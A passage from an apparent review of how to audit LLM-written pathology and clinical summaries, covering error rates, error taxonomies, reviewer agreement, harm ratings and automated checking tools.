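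Graders can give a text a high score even when they have noticed errors in it. *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* (2026) covers model-written reports on flow cytometry, a test that identifies cells by the proteins they carry. One pathologist rated 17 of 20 reports as perfect but noted minor hallucinations in 7, so at least 4 of the reports rated perfect contained a hallucination.

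Agreement figures can mislead when almost all the scores are high. In a radiology example, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (2026), three orthopaedic surgeons rated 100 texts by GPT-5, and the median score was 5 out of 5 for every quality. Two measures of agreement gave very different results for the same ratings: Gwet's AC2 was between 0.93 and 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.02 and 0.05. AC2 is high because the surgeons nearly always gave top marks. Alpha is close to zero because, when one surgeon gave a lower mark, the others were no more likely than chance to mark down the same text. Alpha matters more for an audit, because the purpose is to find the bad summaries.

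### Evaluations from 2026

Most of the models described so far date from 2023 or 2024. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* (Diao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) included more recent models, though no longer the newest ones: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models explained 42 bladder cancer pathology scenarios to patients in Mandarin.

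Two specialist nurses independently reviewed each explanation. A doctor or pathologist made the final decision if the nurses disagreed substantially or if the case met preset criteria for high risk, such as complex pathology findings. The second rule partly solves the problem with the Claude study, because a doctor or pathologist sees the explanations for high-risk cases even if neither nurse noticed anything wrong.

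The reviewers decided 2 of GPT-5.5's 42 explanations needed a major edit or a complete rewrite. The figures were 3 for Claude Opus 4.8, 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 for Qwen2-7B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The differences among the first three are too small to rank them.

GPT-5.5's 4.8% and Claude 3 Opus's 5.03% are close but measure different things. The most common faults in Qwen2-7B's explanations were vague statements about risk and missing reminders to interpret the findings alongside the patient's clinical condition. Diao and colleagues could require a major edit for these faults, but the Claude study had no category for them. The scenarios were also structured summaries prepared for the test and were probably easier to follow than real reports.

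Among studies of research datasets, *ALPaCA* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison with Song and colleagues' audit. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to produce descriptions of tissue from pathology reports and notes, in order to train a model that answers questions about microscope slides. Pathologists compared the summaries for 40 random cases with the original PDFs, checking separately for omissions and hallucinations. Twenty of the cases came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the collection that Song and colleagues used.

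Of the 20 cancer summaries, four omitted the stage and two omitted whether the cancer had invaded the veins. In all six, the scanning software had misaligned a table. Only one of the 20 had an unsupported addition. Song and colleagues' rules would have missed all six omissions. An oncologist would want to know the stage, but Gao and colleagues call the omissions minor because their training questions never cover those details.

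Fereydooni, Homer and Chartash (2026), in *From complexity to clarity*, refined their prompts for GPT-4-turbo on 20 prostate cancer reports and tested them on 24 others. They say the refinement eliminated hallucinations. But with only 24 test reports, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no hallucinations even if one report in ten still led to one.

A study's error rate can double depending on which problems it counts as errors. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026), three models from 2024 turned 125 simulated dictations in mixed Chinese and English into English gross descriptions. Pathologists marked each description for leftover Chinese characters, irrelevant text such as conversational remarks, and factual or other errors. A description with any of these counted as an error. By that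 standard, Llama 3.1 70B had an error rate of 45.6%, but only 22.4% of its descriptions had a factual or other error. The two rates were nearly the same for Qwen2 72B (16.8% and 16.0%), and both were high for Gemma 2 27B (92.8% and 86.4%).

Some studies have no expert grades for the summaries. Akbar, Wales-McGrath and colleagues (2026), in *PathoScribe*, used a small Mistral model to rewrite 50 reports for oncologists, patients and other readers, and scored the results automatically. The versions for oncologists had no wrong numbers but kept only about 70% of the facts that the software could extract from the source. The score doesn't distinguish a missing positive margin from a missing specimen colour. Reviewers gave the system's answers to questions about cases an average of 4.56 out of 5, but they did not grade its summaries.

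### Why 5% and 60% can both be right

The table compares the ways in which five of the teams arrived at an error rate.

| Study | Model and task | Reviewers | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude study | Claude 3 Opus, explanations for patients | Two trainees, then two senior pathologists | Medical errors flagged by a trainee and confirmed by the panel | 5% |
| Diao and colleagues | GPT-5.5, explanations for patients | Two nurses, with a specialist for disputed or high-risk cases | Need for a major edit or rewrite | 5% |
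| Lin, Chang and colleagues | Qwen2 72B, gross descriptions from dictation | Pathologists | Factual errors, irrelevant text or Chinese characters | 17% |
| *Pathology Made Simple* | ChatGPT-4o, one-sentence diagnoses | Two pathologists | Critical errors | 22% |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, one-paragraph summaries for research | One medical student | Any correction, including spelling | 60% |

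The studies in the first and last rows reached seemingly contradictory results from very different source reports. If the Claude study used the same Brooklyn reports as the GPT-4 and Bard study, only 281 of its 1,134 reports described a malignant condition and only 97 gave a tumour stage. The reports averaged 81 words, and many described ordinary findings such as appendicitis, which give a model few chances to miscount lymph nodes. Song and colleagues used only cancer reports. Even if all 57 of Claude's flawed explanations were of malignant cases, they would make up 20% of those cases, so the mix of reports probably explains only part of the gap.

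Another part of the difference arises because Song and colleagues also counted typographical errors and unwanted details. Their rate for factual errors alone would be between 35% and 60%.

The tasks also differed. Song and colleagues' summaries had to repeat results, including the node counts and stages that are easiest to get wrong, while Claude was writing for patients and could leave out many of those details. Claude was also a much more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B.

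Finally, the student had 40 summaries to check and a tool that highlighted the matching passages, whereas the trainees had 1,134 explanations to screen. The trainees knew more pathology, but they probably had less time for each explanation. A team could measure how much the reviewers and their rules contributed to the gap by having both kinds of reviewer grade the same summaries under both sets of rules.

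## How errors are classified, counted and rated for harm

An error rate is hard to interpret without the rules used to count the errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who build evaluation tools commercially, compared two rules on notes that three commercial AI products had written from medical consultations. They used language models as reviewers and gave one of them 1,295 suspected errors in 115 notes, telling it to reject any that it could defensibly explain away. By that standard, 28% of the notes contained an error. When they gave the same model the same list and told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure rose to 97%.

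### Where the types of error overlap

Most errors in a pathology summary fit one of five types: typographical or copied errors, omissions, misstatements (which conflict with the source report), unsupported additions (which have no basis in it) and breaches of the prompt's instructions. Song and colleagues' 36 corrections included every type except omissions.

The types overlap. If a summary drops the "not" from "carcinoma is not present at the margin", it omits only one word but now reports a positive margin. It makes sense to classify an error by what a reader would believe, so this one is a misstatement. *CuraView* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding errors in clinical documents, puts reversed negatives in a separate class because such a small change in wording can alter the assessment of a patient's risk. If the scanning software had dropped the "not" before the model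 read the report, the same mistake would be a copied error.

"No positive nodes" is harder to classify when the report says pNX. The phrase is literally true, because nobody examined any nodes, but most readers would assume that a pathologist had examined them and found them clear. By the same test of what a reader would believe, it is an unsupported addition. A reviewer could also call it an omission, because the summary doesn't mention that nobody looked. The Claude 3 Opus study used neither category and counted such mistakes under cancer stage.

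Fox and colleagues found one kind of error that fit none of the published categories they were using. A doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but notes from two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. The doctor had mentioned the splint, so it wasn't an invention. A pathology summary could have the same kind of error if it gave the original diagnosis after an addendum had revised it.

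The word "hallucination" adds to the confusion. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covers summaries of reports on the removal of blood clots from arteries in the brain, 45% of the hallucinations named a vessel on the wrong side, although a wrong side usually conflicts with the report, so it is a misstatement. Heydari and Alavi (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* that researchers have not agreed on a definition, so their findings are hard to compare.

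### Four schemes applied to one summary

Asgari and colleagues divided the errors in consultation notes written by a June 2023 version of GPT-4 into hallucinations and omissions, and rated each error as major or minor. They called a hallucination a fabrication if the transcript had no evidence for it, a negation if it denied a clinically relevant fact, a causality error if the model guessed at the cause of a condition, and a contextual error if it mixed unrelated topics. Of 191 sentences with hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 causality errors.

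Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, classified a false statement in a summary as an inaccuracy if the doctor's note contained the correct information and as a hallucination if it didn't. They counted omissions separately.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared discharge summaries for newborns leaving intensive care with their medical records, one field at a time. Clinicians listed the 72 fields, such as how long a baby had received antibiotics. An omission was a field that the record could fill but the summary did not. An unsupported assertion was a fact absent from the record, and a contradiction was an entry that conflicted with it. GPT-4o mini both wrote and scored the summaries, so the counts don't represent clinicians' judgement.

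In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues studied summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote from symptoms, medications and other information in their company's cancer care app. A second language model marked 23 of 103 summaries as less than fully faithful to the data, and the researchers sorted the faults by hand. They found temporal errors (wrong dates or sequences), factual hallucinations, failures to follow instructions, and "status confusion", such as describing a finished chemotherapy appointment as upcoming. One of the temporal errors is doubtful because the summary gave the same date as the data, 21 November 2025, and only left out the year.

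To compare the four schemes, take an invented report on a small rectal cancer that a surgeon removed without the surrounding lymph nodes:

> Rectum, local excision: adenocarcinoma, 1.5 cm (pT1). Carcinoma is not present at the deep margin. Lymphovascular and perineural invasion are present. No lymph nodes were submitted (pNX). Mismatch repair testing is pending. The specimen weighs 6 g.

The prompt tells the model to leave out the gross description, and the model writes:

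> The specimen weighs 6 g and contains a 1.5 cm adenocarcinoma of the rectum (pT1). Carcinoma is present at the deep margin. The lymph nodes contain no cancer. Mismatch repair testing is complete.

The summary has five errors. It reverses the margin result, describes unexamined nodes as clear, reports a pending test for faulty DNA repair as complete, leaves out the sentence about cancer in small vessels and around nerves, and includes the weight.

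| Error | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin result reversed | Hallucination (negation) | Inaccuracy | Contradiction | Factual hallucination |
| Unexamined nodes called clear | Hallucination (fabrication) | Hallucination | Unsupported assertion | Factual hallucination |
| Pending test called complete | Hallucination (fabrication) | Inaccuracy | Contradiction | Status confusion |
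| Sentence on invasion left out | One omission | One omission | Two omissions | No category |
| Weight included | Not an error | Not an error | Not an error | Instruction failure |
| **Total errors** | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Called hallucinated or unsupported** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The number of hallucinations or unsupported statements ranges from one to three, depending on the scheme. Three schemes give a total of four errors, but the four in Ahmad and colleagues' scheme include the weight and exclude the missing sentence. Singh and colleagues' total is five if their list has separate fields for vessels and nerves.

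Some of these labels are debatable. The report states that the surgeon submitted no nodes, so a reviewer using Singh and colleagues' scheme could call the second error a contradiction rather than an unsupported assertion, which would reduce the number of unsupported assertions to zero. An auditor who records the wording of the report and the summary for each error can reclassify the errors later under another scheme.

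The choice of scheme also affects which type of error appears most common. Singh and colleagues' list of expected fields makes omissions easy to find, and 1,010 of the 1,084 errors in their AI-written summaries were omissions. Ahmad and colleagues had no category for omissions because they started from summaries with low scores for faithfulness. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits of AI-written consultation notes, but 23% in their own strict review.

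Adding more categories doesn't necessarily help. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors in GPT-4's explanations of breast cancer notes into twelve categories. These included "Hallucination" and "Timing", but also "Awkward Phrasing" and "Clinician Preference", so a total for all twelve would combine false statements with matters of taste.

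### Sentences, summaries and single errors

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences, while Williams and colleagues found them in 42% of 100 summaries. Both teams used the June 2023 release of GPT-4, and much of the apparent difference comes from counting sentences in one study and whole summaries in the other.

If a sentence has probability p of containing an error, and errors in different sentences are independent, the probability that a summary of n sentences has at least one is:

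1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and n = 20, the formula gives 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences, which raises the result to 35%. That is much closer to Williams and colleagues' 42%, although the two teams also used different source documents and definitions.

The errors are probably not independent. A confusing report can cause several errors in one summary, and a model that reads pNX as pN0 may repeat the mistake when describing the stage and explaining the outlook. If errors cluster this way, fewer summaries contain an error than the formula predicts, but the affected summaries contain more errors each.

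The hallucination rate also depends on the prompt. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 notes in each, mostly to compare prompts and ways of generating notes. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and that experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Those 54 were in at most 25 notes, so even if the other 137 were each in a different note, no more than 162 of the 450 notes (36%) contained a hallucination. Another experiment produced only three hallucinations in 25 notes. The 1.47% rate is an average across very different setups and doesn't describe any one of them.

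Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 findings in their full review of 565 notes. If these had been scattered at random, about 67% of the notes would have contained at least one, but only 31% did. Double counting partly explains the gap, because the team ran twelve overlapping searches that could find the same mistake more than once. They estimated that the 618 findings represented about 265 distinct errors, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random. Other ways of grouping the findings gave 352 to 529 distinct errors.

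Counting errors requires rules about where one ends and the next begins. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), annotators marked the shortest stretch of text that contained an error and put only one error in each stretch. If a summary said that a patient had received Tylenol and ciprofloxacin and the record mentioned neither, they counted two errors. By this rule, a sentence in a pathology summary that wrongly called a tumour positive for both oestrogen receptors and HER2 would also contain two errors, although a count of erroneous sentences would include it only once.

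Omissions need a different denominator, because a missing statement isn't in any sentence of the summary. Asgari and colleagues found that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained relevant information missing from the notes. There were 3.8 omitted sentences per note and 0.42 hallucinated ones, so omissions were about nine times as common. Comparing the 3.45% with the 1.47% for hallucinations gives a ratio of only a little over two, because the two percentages have different denominators.

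A longer source report also lowers the omission rate without making the summary more complete. If a pathologist adds ten sentences about the colour and texture of a specimen, a summary that leaves out the positive margin will have a lower omission rate. A fairer denominator is the number of findings the summary should contain, such as those in the synoptic section.

*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) has clinicians check each element of a summary for missing details. This narrower check makes omissions easier to judge, but it can miss findings that the summary never mentions.

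Reviewers also need a rule for information in the wrong place. Fox and colleagues' model reviewers didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note. The team examined 40 rejected omissions and found that 10 had been rejected for this reason. In a long pathology summary, an auditor might reasonably require a positive margin to appear with the diagnosis, where a surgeon would look for it.

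Reviews of the field often list error rates together even when they are measured in different units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations in medical summaries. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so it is not comparable with a rate per summary.

### Who decides how harmful an error is

An error's type doesn't determine its severity. In the invented rectal cancer summary, wrongly reporting a positive margin could lead to an unnecessary operation, while wrongly reporting clear nodes could give false reassurance. The error in the specimen's weight would probably harm nobody.

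Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, and they concluded that hallucinations were more likely to lead to harm. That is true of an individual error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations. An auditor who checked only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

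Williams and colleagues rated errors on a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The 122 errors in GPT-4's summaries averaged 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, omissions 0.67 and inaccuracies 0.70.

The score for hallucinations is low partly because of what the team counted as one. Of the 48 hallucinations, 15 filled in details that someone had removed to protect the patient's identity, much as Llama 3.1 invented an age for the patient described earlier. Many others were follow-up instructions or warnings about when to return to hospital, which were often appropriate but weren't in the doctor's note. Excluding these kinds of error raised the share of summaries with no errors from 33% to 47%. Annotators in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) followed a more lenient rule and accepted general medical advice even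 if it was absent from the source.

The worst cases also have little effect on the average. One summary attributed the patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. This error scored 6, but removing it would lower the average only from 0.57 to about 0.53. Two omissions scored 4, including one summary that didn't mention that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke. A count of errors above a chosen level of harm is more useful than the average, because it would include these three serious errors and wouldn't change with the number of trivial ones.

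One emergency physician assigned all of these scores. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two of the authors assessed the errors' impact on safety, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing prompts they were testing. The ratings may be fair, but an outside doctor would have had less reason to rate the errors leniently.

Even with written definitions, doctors can disagree about severity. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team regraded 20 errors on a three-level scale, giving 16 the same grade as the automated process and 4 a higher one. A clinician outside the team tended to give lower grades. The intended reader also matters. In Proctor and colleagues' study, urologists saw a potential for severe harm in explanations that worried none of the pathologists.

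Asgari and colleagues' scale of harm, which they adapted from the assessment of medical devices, also accounts for how many people an error could affect. The death of one patient is a "major" consequence, while the deaths of several are "catastrophic". When a hospital summarizes all its pathology reports with the same model and prompt, an error such as misreading pNX may recur in hundreds of reports, so the harm could be much greater than a rating of one summary suggests.

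### When reviewers disagree

Williams and colleagues had two trainee emergency doctors review each summary. Before discussing their differences, the trainees agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because the trainees judged ten sections of each summary separately and most sections contained no error. If each had flagged 6% of sections for omissions at random, which is close to the final rate for GPT-4, they would have agreed on 89% of sections.

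Researchers often correct for chance agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With a flagging rate of 6%, agreement of 91.9% gives a kappa of about 0.3. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.26 for physicians who judged whether doctors had made errors in patients' care. Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from ten clinicians who judged whether suspected errors in medical notes were genuine.

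Reviewers looking at the same altered text can disagree about whether an error planted by researchers matters. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinicians and trainees judged whether 117 planted errors were meaningful, and they agreed on 81 (69%). Since they answered yes 80% of the time, chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement.

Reviewers also disagree about errors in human-written text. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists corrected both AI-written and original X-ray reports. More than one radiologist made the same correction in 74 of 369 cases (20%) for the AI-written reports and in 15% of cases for the originals. A team that counted every correction to the AI-written reports would find about five times as many errors as one that required two radiologists to agree.

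Suppose two pathologists review the same 100 summaries and each flags 20, but only 8 summaries are on both lists. They agree on 76 of the 100, which gives a kappa of 0.25, close to that of the primary care physicians. The error rate is 8% if both must flag a summary, 20% if the team uses one pathologist's list alone, and 32% if a flag from either is enough. The pathologists could discuss the 24 disputed summaries and agree on a single figure, but another pair might reach a different one.

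Disagreement between reviewers matters less in a comparison of two models if the same people review both sets of summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. A strict reviewer will then find more errors in both sets, and the difference between the models may still be informative. If different people review each model's summaries, a stricter reviewer can make one model look worse. Publishing each reviewer's original list of errors alongside the agreed list would let readers see how much the error rate depends on the reviewers.

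## Tools that help a reviewer find errors

A reviewer comparing a summary with a pathology report spends much of the time looking for the relevant passage in the report. Some tools shorten that search. Others check the summaries automatically and pass only the suspicious ones to a person, which saves more time but means the audit can miss errors the software doesn't detect.

### Two text boxes in a browser

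In Song and colleagues' study, a medical student audited the summaries on a web page that showed the source report and the summary in separate text boxes. When the student selected words in one box, the page highlighted the corresponding text in the other. The student could correct the summary on the same screen. The page uses only HTML and JavaScript and runs without an internet connection, so reports can stay on the reviewer's computer, which would suit a hospital.

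An ordinary difference checker, like those programmers use to compare two versions of a file, marks every insertion and deletion. It works well when most of the words are the same, but even an accurate summary changes most of them. If the report says "Three sentinel lymph nodes contain no carcinoma" and the summary says "The sentinel nodes are clear (0/3)", a difference checker marks nearly the whole sentence as changed. Song and colleagues add that summaries often fix typing errors in the source, which a difference checker would also mark.

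Their paper doesn't explain how the tool finds the corresponding text. The tool is a small page that works offline, so it probably searches for identical or similar strings rather than using a language model. If so, selecting "HER2" would find every mention of it in the report, but selecting a whole rewritten sentence might find nothing, and the reviewer would have to try a distinctive word instead.

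Finding the same words in the report doesn't show that the summary uses them correctly. The student corrected mix-ups more than any other kind of error, and in a mix-up every phrase can come from the report. Suppose specimen A contains cancer and specimen B is benign, and the summary swaps them. Selecting "invasive carcinoma" leads to the right line of the report, but the reviewer still has to notice which specimen that line describes.

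The tool is least helpful with omissions. A reviewer can select each finding in the report and see whether the tool highlights any text in the summary. If it highlights nothing, the finding may be missing or paraphrased, and the reviewer has to read the summary to find out which.

### Links from the summary to the source

Other tools link the summary to the source in advance. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes summaries in which individual phrases link to passages in the source. In a usability study, some readers began with the summary and followed the links to the source, and some began with the source. Starting from the source could help a reviewer notice omissions, because a passage without a link may have been left out of the summary.

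Software can link each summary sentence to its source passages while the model is writing. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) does this for clinical summaries using the model's attention weights, internal numbers that control how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. The method cites the passages that most influenced each sentence. It also scores how well the source grounds the sentence, and a low score may indicate a hallucination. However, a passage can influence a sentence without supporting it. A model that misreads pNX as pN0 may well have drawn on the right line of the report, so the link would look correct.

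Another approach is to match medical concepts instead of words. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* uses MedCat, a program that finds medical terms in a text and links them to entries in standard vocabularies. "Spread to the liver" and "hepatic metastasis" could then count as the same concept. A concept found only in the summary may be an unsupported addition, and one found only in the source may be an omission. Matching concepts alone can still miss a misstatement, since "HER2" appears in both texts even if the summary gets the result wrong.

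Finding the relevant passage in the record helps software check a summary, just as it helps a human reviewer. In the 2024 thesis *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians used a decision tree to classify errors in summaries of hospital stays and marked them as minor or critical. The summaries copied much of their text from the records, yet the clinicians found false claims and critical omissions that existing automatic measures had missed. Across 42 variants, these measures agreed with the clinicians more consistently when the software compared the summary with short matching passages than with longer stretches of the record.

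Reviewers also need to see what the model received. When Ahmad and colleagues had clinicians rate summaries in their cancer care app, the clinicians marked some down for missing medication details that the model had never been given. They marked others down for outdated information, because the screen didn't make clear which dates the summary covered. The company now displays the source data with each summary. In pathology, this would let a reviewer tell whether the model failed to use an addendum or never received it.

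*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that writes reports on diabetes risk, displays the results of its automatic checks in a panel between the report and the patient's data. If a check fails, the panel opens and shows the report's statement beside what the data support. The doctor can then accept or override the result. To demonstrate this, the researchers planted a claim in a report that fasting blood glucose was rising when the data showed it was stable. If every check passes, the panel stays closed under a heading such as "Verified". This keeps the screen tidy, but the doctor sees the same heading if the checks have missed an error.

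An accurate link can also discourage further reading. Suppose a summary says "HER2 negative" and links to a line of the final diagnosis that says the same, but an addendum two pages later reports that a repeat test was positive. The reviewer has seen apparent proof and has little reason to keep reading. *Traceable Text* doesn't establish how often this happens, because its study used one kind of source text and mainly measured whether readers could find and reconcile information.

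### A trial of flagged errors

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested whether clinicians find more omissions when software points to likely ones. Their system uses GPT-5-mini to score every sentence of the source and the summary. It puts a red flag on summary sentences that seem unsupported and a blue flag on source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary.

Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. The summaries covered consultations and hospital stays, not pathology. The clinicians highlighted important information that was missing and then edited the summary. Reviews took an average of 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without.

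| Share of omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by the software | – | 56.7% |
| Highlighted by the clinician but not flagged | – | 22.3% |

The rise to 79.0% is the main result, but it counts every correct software flag, including those the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own highlights rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance (P = 0.08). There is also little evidence that the flags improved the finished summaries. An automated check found similar reductions in omissions with and without flags, and clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not those sentences had a red flag.

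More encouragingly, the flags don't seem to have made clinicians search the unflagged text less carefully. The software failed to flag 43.3% of the omissions, and clinicians with flags found about 52% of these (22.3% of all omissions). Clinicians without flags found 50.4% of all omissions. The comparison is rough, because there were only three clinicians and the omissions that the software missed may have been easier for people to spot.

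### How long a review takes

Song and colleagues don't report how long the student took. The 11 minutes in the flagging trial is probably too high an estimate for pathology, because the trial's source texts averaged 52 sentences for consultations and 115 for hospital stays.

Radiology reports are closer in length to pathology reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, timed three radiologists as they looked for errors in the text of 300 reports, without the images. The radiologists averaged between 56 and 68 seconds per report. X-ray reports took them about half a minute and MRI reports about 80 seconds. An auditor has to read a summary as well as a report, so may need more than a minute.

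Reviewing 1,000 summaries would take about 17 hours at one minute each, or 190 hours at 11.4 minutes each. A hospital that produces thousands of reports a month would struggle to pay for either, so many teams use software to select which summaries a person reads.

### Rules and routing

The simplest checkers are fixed rules. For pathology, a rule could reject any summary that lists more cancerous lymph nodes than were examined, or flag any tumour size that isn't in the source report. Such rules take little computation and check every summary the same way, but a size from the wrong tumour would pass because the number is in the report.

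Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, propose dividing the work between rules and people. They had language models fill in a 185-field form from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, filled in 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields correctly, but only 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of categorical ones, where it had to interpret negatives and match synonyms to a fixed list.

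A research assistant who did the same task averaged 98.4% and made different mistakes. For example, the assistant would read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but fail to split it across three fields. Li and colleagues suggest using rules to check dates and numbers, having people check the fields that need interpretation, and linking each field to its source text.

The division is sensible but may save little work, because only 8 of the fields were dates or numbers, while 176 were text or categories. A correctly formatted date can also be wrong. Average accuracy would be a poor guide to the workload too, because the model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports, particularly those with unusual layouts or many negatives. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most raised its average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%.

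For very large collections, teams sometimes use rules to choose which summaries a second model reads, and then have people check its work. Zhang, Xie and colleagues did this in *Resp-Agent* (2026) with 238,074 short summaries of information about recordings of breathing and coughing. Their rules flagged 3,356 summaries that were empty, cut off or too long, or that repeated the prompt. A second model examined these and a random sample of 2,300 that had passed the rules. It rewrote 1,774 of the flagged summaries, and the researchers reviewed every rewrite by hand.

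The paper divides the 1,774 rewrites by all 238,074 summaries and presents the resulting 0.75% as evidence of high fidelity. But the second model also found problems in 116 of the 2,300 summaries that had passed the rules, or 5.0%. If that share holds for the rest, nearly 12,000 summaries with some kind of problem passed the rules. Many of these problems may be trivial, but the 0.75% measures how often summaries were rewritten, not how often they contained errors. The paper also mentions human review of a sample, but its detailed account of the audit gives no error rate from such a review. A human-reviewed error rate for the summaries that the second model had approved would have been more informative, and a later section explains how to estimate it.

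### How accurate are model checkers?

In the largest of these tests, Wang and colleagues used language models to look for errors in 95,582 Chinese radiology reports that doctors had written. A radiology report describes the images and then summarizes the main findings in an impression, so checking the impression against the description resembles checking a summary against its source. Senior radiologists had already reviewed the reports in their normal work, but 4.6% still contained an error.

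In a preliminary test of five models on 10,000 reports, Qwen3 performed best, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the whole collection, it flagged 99% of the reports that had an error, and 90% of its flags were correct. A person who read only the flagged reports would read about 5% of the total.

The table gives its F1 score for each type of error. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of errors found), and a perfect score is 1.

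| Type of error | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A finding in the description is missing from the impression | 0.89 |
| Inconsistency | The description reports a fracture and the impression rules it out | 0.83 |
| Wrong side | Left instead of right | 0.94 |
| Wrong word | A typing error or irrelevant text | 0.98 |
| Other | Centimetres instead of millimetres | 1.00 |

The omissions category also includes the reverse problem, a diagnosis in the impression with no basis in the description. The model's recall for this category was 0.96 and its precision was 0.83. For inconsistencies, its recall was 0.93 and its precision was 0.75, so one flag in four was a false alarm.

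These results may not carry over to summaries written by a language model. Typing errors and misnumbered lists, which Qwen3 detected almost perfectly, are less common in a model's writing than in a person's. The error types that matter most in a summary are the ones Qwen3 detected least well. The results held up fairly well at a second hospital, although performance was lower on spine reports, with an average F1 of 0.84 across categories.

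In a comparison on 300 reports that all contained errors, Qwen3 correctly categorized 320 of 335 errors, while the three radiologists correctly categorized 223, 178 and 152. Qwen3 took under six seconds per report. An error that a radiologist noticed but miscategorized counted as a failure, so the radiologists probably noticed more errors than these counts include.

High overall agreement between a model and clinicians can hide poor agreement about errors. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements with those of two psychiatric clinicians on timelines built from patients' records. Only 4% of the events in the timelines were wrong. Agreement was 0.986 for correct events but 0.669 for errors, so roughly a third of the errors one side identified were not identified by the other. The senior radiologists who set the reference standard for Wang and colleagues also agreed less about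 errors, at 0.79 for reports with an error and 0.99 for reports without one.

An automated checker can also give low scores for unimportant faults. Ahmad and colleagues used a Mistral model to score 103 summaries, and some received very low marks for completeness. The researchers read these summaries and found that the main fault was omitting the patient's name after the first sentence, when the prompt had asked for it in every sentence. A hospital that used this score to choose summaries for review would have directed its clinicians to summaries whose main fault was a missing name.

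### Choosing how much to flag

A checker that gives each sentence a score needs a cutoff, and a stricter cutoff catches more errors but gives the reviewer more to read. Bedi and colleagues set theirs with documents whose errors were already known. Suppose there are n of these, and that at a given cutoff, k of them contain at least one unsupported sentence that the software fails to flag. The team chooses the cutoff with the fewest flags for which:

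(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 100 documents, k can be at most 14. The chance that a new document of the same kind contains an unsupported sentence that isn't flagged is no more than 15%. This limit applies to the average over all documents, so the chance could be much higher for a rare cancer. A team can lower the 15% limit if it is willing to read more flagged sentences.

Across five collections of medical texts, this method flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Checking for omissions took more work. To meet its target, the software had to flag 26% of the source sentences in short radiology reports and more than 60% in long hospital records, which would save a reviewer little reading. Pathology reports are probably more like the radiology reports, though the study didn't include any.

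The choice of checker greatly affects the reviewers' workload. In two collections, Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, met the target for unsupported sentences only by flagging every sentence. If a hospital can't send reports to an outside company, a small local checker may save its reviewers no time.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

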